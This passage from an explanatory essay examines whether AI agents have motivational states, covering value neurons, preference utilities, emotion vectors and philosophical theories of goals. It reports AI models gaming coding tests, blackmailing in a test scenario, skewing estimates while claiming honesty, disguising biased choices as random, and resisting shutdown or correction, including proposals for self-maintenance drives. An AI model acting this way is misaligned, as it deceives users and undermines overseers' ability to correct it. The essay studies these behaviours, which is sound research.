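| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The model's performance clearly depends on these neurons, but the result doesn't show that it depends on them *as estimates of value*. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs could still drink normally, so we could tell that the drugs had affected their motivation. A model that solves 1.2 per cent of its problems may have lost its ability to do mathematics altogether. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons may matter because their activity is unusually large. They found that disabling value neurons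 in layer 2 did more damage than disabling any of four other sorts of neuron known to have outsized effects. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. It would be more informative to raise or lower the estimate slightly and see whether the model gives up sooner or tries another method.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict how much the expected reward changes at each step of the reasoning. They used it to find what they call dopamine neurons, after the cells that seem to carry prediction errors in animals. In their examples, one such neuron became more active when a model that had been likely to fail found the crucial step, and less active when a model that had been likely to succeed made a mistake. Overall, the match is looser than in these examples. In one model, the correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged only 0.28 across layers, even at the best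 setting.

The signal is still useful for choosing between steps. When models proposed four possible next steps at a time and the dopamine probe picked one, they solved 72.3 per cent of problems on average, compared with 66.1 per cent when the choice was random. But the researchers connected the estimate to the choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model makes that connection when it works alone.

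Xu and colleagues intend the comparison with the brain as an analogy between computational roles, and their "neurons" are just positions in a list that were useful to a probe. The analogy is also incomplete, because dopamine errors change what an animal learns, whereas a language model's connections stay fixed while it answers. The model might still learn from the text in its prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of learning in an older model, Llama 3 70B.

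Expecting success also isn't the same as wanting it, and so far value neurons seem to represent expectation more than desire.

### Rankings that predict other choices

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took the simpler approach of asking models what they preferred. They gave each model many choices between two outcomes, then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the outcomes the model was more likely to choose had higher utilities. This works only if the choices are coherent. If a model preferred bread to cake, cake to fruit and fruit to bread, no set of numbers would fit.

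The utilities often fit a model's choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and outcomes such as saving a number of people from a certain country or saving giant pandas. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to calculate them. The rankings in such studies often include preferences that developers didn't intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

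A model's ranking of options can be coherent but still depend on the prompt. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites experiments in which giving a model a persona or examples to follow substantially changed the preferences it expressed. It also cites work that found irregularities in models' choices between money and comfort.

Coherence also doesn't show that a preference motivates anything. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman gave their models four sorts of writing task, such as essays and translations. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. One version offered an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and another offered one that it had ranked low. Three other language models then judged which text was better without seeing what was at stake. The researchers used the same method to compare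 other changes to the prompt:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first produced the better text |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause would benefit | No cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference, even when the gap in utility was large. Offering to save 1,000 people produced no better writing than offering nothing.

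A plea for effort improved the models' writing, so they weren't already doing their best. This counts against the objection that they were like a conscientious translator, who does the same work whichever charity benefits. The results for harmful causes are harder to square with the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate these models. Their writing got worse when a harmful cause stood to gain, so the stakes did matter there. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and this training may have produced a reluctance that stated preferences don't. They also left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost.

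### Preferences that show up uninvited

Other studies from 2026 had mixed results. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer standard questions about their preferences and play strategic games. Their answers suggested more concern for the other player's payoff and the environment than their moves did.

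The best evidence that preferences do affect behaviour comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for accurate estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, which would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was good. When an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million, while writing that it was being honest.

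This shows that something other than the evidence about giraffes affected the answer. It is less clear that a preference measured beforehand would have predicted it, because the researchers mostly inferred the models' values from the biases themselves. If our only evidence that a model values good causes is that it favoured the good cause, then citing that value as the reason only relabels the behaviour.

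One of their experiments avoids this problem. Models first said how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they liked, and they usually presented the choice as random. They remained biased even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Stated preferences therefore predict some choices the models make for another purpose.

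Betley and colleagues note that many of their effects are small, and that a model may not pursue the same values elsewhere. The two sets of results may be compatible. When a model estimates giraffe spots or breaks a tie, its answer directly settles the outcome, whereas writing a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. Rats in new bodily states behaved somewhat similarly, changing the action just before the food but not the earlier one. However, an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The studies also used mostly different models, which might explain the difference in results. Giving the same models both a tie to break and an essay to write, with the same outcomes at stake, would help separate these explanations.

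### How these states do on the three tests

Emotion vectors explain fairly well why the same percept motivates one agent and not another. In one experiment, two prompts described a big anniversary party in identical words. In one prompt, the user had first said that their marriage had been going really well lately, and in the other that it had been really hard. Activity in the model's later layers differed on the identical words, and the "happy" vector was more active before the reply to the happier user. This difference came from the earlier text, not from a bodily need such as hunger. In one example that does resemble a low battery, the "desperate" vector became active during a long coding session as the model detected how much of its limited supply of tokens it had used.

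The vectors also respond to situations that nobody put on a list. Byrnes had to explain how inborn drives become connected to concepts that the brain learns later. A language model doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it learns its concepts and the feelings that go with them from the same text. The version of Sonnet 4.5 trained only to predict text already ranked the 64 activities much as the finished model did, though later training made it like harmful activities less. The model seems to have taken most of its evaluations from people who already wanted things, so this account explains how the evaluations spread to new cases better than where they came from.

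Utilities do worst on the relabelling test. Researchers calculate them from choices, and they predict further choices of the same kind very well, but not how hard a model will work. Value neurons do somewhat better because researchers can find and disable them, but nobody has shown that they steer a model towards one option over another. The emotion vectors come from stories unrelated to coding or blackmail, and adding them changes what the model does. They are therefore the best candidates here for motivational states, whether or not we also call them desires.

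But the "desperate" vector was also active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. There it represented the executive's desperation, like an entry in the detective's notes. Later in the same test it helped drive the assistant's own blackmail, more like the shopper's list. Since the vector is the same in both cases, the rest of the network must use it differently.

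## Does an artificial agent need such a mapping for its goals to explain its behaviour?

Engineers often explain an artificial agent's behaviour by citing a goal, without knowing how the agent gets from its input to a motivational state. For example, they might say that a chatbot cheated because it wanted to pass the test. Whether such an explanation requires the agent to have a motivational state depends on what we expect a goal to explain.

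A goal that explains an agent's behaviour lets us predict what the agent will do in new situations, say what it would have done with a different goal, and identify something we could change to alter its behaviour. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver bread to the station. We can predict that it will take another street when the usual one is closed. If its goal had been to reach the library, it would have turned left at the bridge. Replacing "station" with "library" somewhere in the robot should send it to the library. A robot that only replays a recorded series of turns might reach the station just as often, but it would drive into the barrier on the closed street.

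Theorists disagree about what has to be inside an agent for its goals to explain its behaviour. Their views are easiest to compare on three cases: a thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C, the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right, although its designers wanted it to get a coin, and a language model.

### Goals as useful descriptions

Interpretationists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think an agent has a goal if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the view as holding that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. For interpretationists, the system's internal workings aren't directly relevant.

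MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. We guess that it wants the cheese, use the guess to predict its moves, and see how much better we do than chance:

score = average ln(p) + ln(number of possible moves)

Here *p* is the probability we gave to the move the mouse actually made. We try every level of competence and keep the one that best predicts the mouse's moves, so we don't have to assume that the mouse is perfect. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely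 to be an accident.

A working thermostat would score 0.69 for each decision to switch the heating on or off. If it decided once a minute, its total could reach about 1,000 in a day, so a high score is strong evidence that something isn't acting at random but little evidence of how sophisticated it is. If the heating gets stuck on in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, the goal of keeping the room at 20°C no longer helps predict whether the heating is on, while the goal of keeping the heating on predicts it perfectly.

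In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can describe any system with outputs as pursuing some goal. We could describe even a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Ruling out such silly goals requires a further principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett accepts that a system has beliefs and desires only where they explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This probably excludes the thermostat. If you hold an ice pack against one in a warm room, the heating comes on. You would expect this if you thought of the thermostat as a temperature-sensitive switch, but not if you thought it wanted the room to be at 20°C.

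The CoinRun agent is a better candidate, since hardly anyone could predict its moves by following the pixels through its network. Once the researchers moved the coin, "go right" predicted its moves much better than "get the coin". An interpretationist can therefore say going right was the agent's goal, though nobody knows exactly what produced it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is a fact about which goal an agent has. A mouse looking for cheese in a maze might want a particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could only eat later. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from an agent's internals.

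That conclusion seems too strong. Different descriptions of a goal often lead to different predictions, and researchers can set up situations to test which is right, as they did by moving the coin. Some ambiguity will always remain, but a measurement that depends on a choice can still be informative. For example, a train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, our measurement can still be wrong.

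Interpretationists disagree more about language models. *AI Wellbeing* argues that every viable interpretationist theory attributes beliefs and desires to language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes and tests code, and changes its plan when a test fails. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning goals. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and a slightly different prompt can change the behaviour a lot. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these systems have desires.

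One reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent. The agent playing chess with you has the goal of winning, and no goal involving the poem you asked for yesterday. Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour. This second reply could be true, but almost any helpful answer would fit it, so it risks explaining as little as the rock's goal does. It would explain more if it predicted which users a model would disappoint.

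### A state that does the work of a desire

Interpretationism is good for predicting an agent's behaviour but less helpful for intervening on it, because a description of an agent is not a part of the agent that we can change. Functionalists look for an internal state that plays the causal role of a desire, combining with information about the world to produce action.

A thermostat's setting is separate from its thermometer, much as a desire is separate from a belief, and if we turn the dial to 23°C, the room warms to 23°C. The CoinRun agent has no such dial. But the thermostat's setting can affect the room only through the heater. If the heater breaks, the thermostat won't close a window, whereas a hungry person who finds the bakery's front door locked will try the side door.

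In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not systems trained only to match correct answers. On Dretske's account, the hungry animal must learn to respond selectively to what its internal states indicate. Butlin points out that a program that learns to label pictures does this too. He distinguishes reinforcement learning because it is sensitive to what an output leads to. Labelling a picture "cat" has no effect on the next picture, but jumping in the video game CoinRun changes what appears on the screen, and training strengthens jumps that lead to a reward later.

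By this standard, the CoinRun agent qualifies, but an ordinary thermostat does not because it learns nothing. A language model trained only to predict human text is like the picture labeller, because its guess doesn't change the next word of the text. Once developers also train it by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, it is more like the game player. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article, sets the stricter condition that an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted differently. The CoinRun agent would probably fail because it reacts without explicit planning, while a coding agent that compares two plans might pass.

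Showing that something is an agent doesn't tell us which of its states is the desire. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it found its way across a grid to a goal square. The model did about equally well when they rotated or mirrored the grid, so it wasn't relying on a habit like "go right". But in grids where a key was useless, it still picked the key up 17 per cent of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

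The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The resulting map was blurred, but the square it marked as the most likely goal was on average less than two squares from the real one. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of the model's mistakes therefore look like attempts to reach the right goal from mistaken beliefs about where things were. But overall, the map predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did.

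The researchers found the map harder to change than to read. They replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, at particular points in the text. Even a perfect map would have been closer to a belief than to a desire, because an agent trying to *avoid* the goal square would also need to know where that square was. The emotion vectors in Claude come closer to what functionalists want, since adding one changed how often the model cheated.

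Researchers can also change an agent's goal without finding it, by altering the training levels as they did in CoinRun. This supports claims about how behaviour would differ if the goal changed, but it requires training a new agent each time and doesn't show what else the training altered.

### Motivation without the feeling

The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* that machines need motivation but don't need to feel it. He suspects that when people are hungry, a single process in the brain produces both their feeling of being motivated and their search for food. If he is right, people tend to mistake the feeling for the cause of the search.

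Part of the evidence is that *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Suri finds it hard to believe that the worm has anything like the feeling people describe. If need can change the worm's behaviour without that feeling, it could do the same in a machine.

This argument is reasonable for machines but weaker for people, because human feelings may do a job that the worm's nervous system does in some other way. Under Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis, for instance, anticipated feelings are the cause of action. But Suri's case for motivated machines doesn't depend on whether human feelings have this role.

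According to Suri, a motivated machine would select the kind of action that a situation calls for and pursue it with suitable intensity. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off does neither. A heat pump that works harder in a colder room adjusts its intensity, but it has only one kind of action. The CoinRun agent has no needs of its own that could affect whether it heads for the wall.

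Suri says that current systems can carry out actions but don't really regulate them to suit the context. That seems too sweeping for language models. When Claude's attempts at a task failed, the "desperate" vector seems to have contributed to its switch from honest solutions to cheating, which is a different kind of action and not just more effort.

### Does a motivated agent need something to lose?

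In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that no digital agent has motivation of its own, however lifelike it seems. Living things fluctuate constantly at the scale of cells and molecules, and their structure channels these fluctuations into action. On this view, a change in a brain's physical activity is itself a change in what the animal believes or wants. Engineers build digital computers to suppress fluctuations, so that each component is reliably on or off and the same program runs identically on any machine. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters, which would display the same message if lamps replaced the fire.

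A digital agent does only what its code and cost function determine. Kiefer thinks this predicts reward hacking, because an agent governed entirely by a number has no reason to avoid manipulating that number directly. People can gradually change what drives them, for example by changing their habits, but a program has no motive to rewrite the rules that determine its motives. Copying the body's setpoints into the cost function, along the lines of Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula, wouldn't solve the problem, since the result would still be a rule in digital code.

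Reward hacking is poor evidence for this. Kiefer acknowledges that people do something similar when they take addictive drugs. Steering changed how often Claude cheated while the hardware stayed the same, so the hardware can't determine whether an agent cheats. Kiefer could answer that every digital agent remains prone to cheating. To test that, researchers would need to compare digital agents with agents trained for the same tasks but running on hardware that exploits its own fluctuations. Some groups have started to develop such hardware.

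An old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it cools, is a difficult case for this theory because the bending is both the physical process and the whole "computation". Kiefer would presumably say that the strip has no cognition for its physics to carry out and that, unlike a fire or an animal, it does nothing to keep itself going.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents that can break down permanently and whose basic drive is self-maintenance, which means preventing such a breakdown. A terminal state is one that the agent can't leave whatever it does. An agent's *integrity* is its ability to avoid terminal states, and its *vulnerability* is how much changes to its sensors, motors or decision-making raise its chance of entering one. A robot whose camera gets worse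 as its battery drains is vulnerable, because it may no longer be able to find the charger.

Since no agent can foresee every danger, they suggest it should keep its options open. They measure this by *empowerment*, roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. If a robot can step reliably onto any of four squares, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner where two of its four moves leave it standing still, it has only three possible outcomes, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

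The group thinks this drive could lead to care for others. Other agents can increase or limit a robot's options, and cooperating agents can often achieve more than any of them could alone. A robot that plans far enough ahead therefore has reason to keep its partners working, and it may come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself.

The evidence so far doesn't really support that last step. In one cited experiment, agents had to keep their own internal variables stable to survive. Seeing a partner's condition didn't lead them to help; they helped only when the partner's needs counted in their own drive, so the experimenters had supplied the care. On the argument from cooperation, a robot also has less reason to care about anyone it doesn't need.

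Unlike Kiefer's theory, this proposal can be tried in a simulation, and it passes the relabelling test. We can calculate how close a robot is to a terminal state before it moves, so we add information when we say that it went to the charger to keep itself running, rather than just that it went to the charger. The proposal doesn't show that agents without such a drive have no goals that explain their behaviour. Coding agents already carry out long tasks without anyone having given them a need to survive, although Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that any generally intelligent agent will need inborn drives, starting with self-preservation.

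### Where the verdicts differ

Applied to the three cases, the positions come out roughly as follows:

| Position | Thermostat | CoinRun agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | No goal, if "switch" predicts as well | A goal of going right | Goals, if they are stable enough across prompts |
| Functionalism | A setting, but no learning and no choice of means | An agent for Butlin, but not if agency requires modelling alternatives | Plausible, if researchers can find a state with the right role |
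| Suri | Not motivated | Not motivated | Not yet motivated, though emotion vectors complicate this |
| Kiefer | No motivation | No motivation | No motivation |
| Homeostatic agents | Nothing it does keeps it working | Failure only restarts the level | No body to maintain |

The sharpest disagreement is over the CoinRun agent, and much of it comes from people asking different questions. Kiefer could accept that "it goes right" predicts the agent's moves and still deny that the agent cares about going right. We can predict its moves without knowing how input becomes motivation. But we can say what would happen if the goal were different only if something in the agent or its training could change the goal, and we can change the goal directly only if we know roughly what that something is. None of this seems to require a feeling or a body.

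### Would it be safer to know?

Developers who can judge an agent's goals only by its behaviour may be badly misled. The CoinRun agent looked perfect in training. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with harmful goals could behave well in a safety test because this served those goals. If developers knew the mapping from input to motivation, they could check the system for wrong goals before releasing it, and perhaps correct them.

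In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), researchers inserted either a harmful choice or a refusal into a model's text just before it acted. The model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after a harmful choice and 3 per cent of the time after a refusal. The written choice is therefore a good place to check what this model is about to do, but it doesn't reveal why a model would choose harm. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless tasks is close to zero in models trained only to predict text, appears with later training, and can shift after further narrow training. Developers could use training to strengthen this preference, but someone else could presumably use it to weaken the preference.

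Giving an agent a drive to maintain itself is riskier than giving it only a task, because its reason to resist correction lasts longer. A robot whose only goal is to deliver bread has a reason to stop people from switching it off until it has delivered the last loaf, but a robot whose goal is to keep running still has one afterwards. Even without a survival drive, any goal can be a reason to resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal is, and its argument requires only goal-directed behaviour and some further assumptions, not feelings or human-like values.

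Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that their agents might resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. This reply would be more convincing if the agents depended on people for something they couldn't take by force or provide for themselves, such as repairs.

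Minai thinks we can't avoid the trade-off, because the independence and creativity that make an agent useful also allow it to deceive and disobey. We should expect at most "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. The comparison is less reassuring because Minai also expects such agents to out-think people and perhaps to keep learning for far longer than a human lifetime.

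Kiefer sees a natural limit on the danger. Developers can copy and enlarge digital systems almost without end, but Kiefer thinks those systems have no real motives. In Kiefer's view, a truly motivated agent would be tied to its own hardware and much harder to scale up. Even if that is right, a digital agent that reliably acts as if it wanted something could cause the same damage as one that did.
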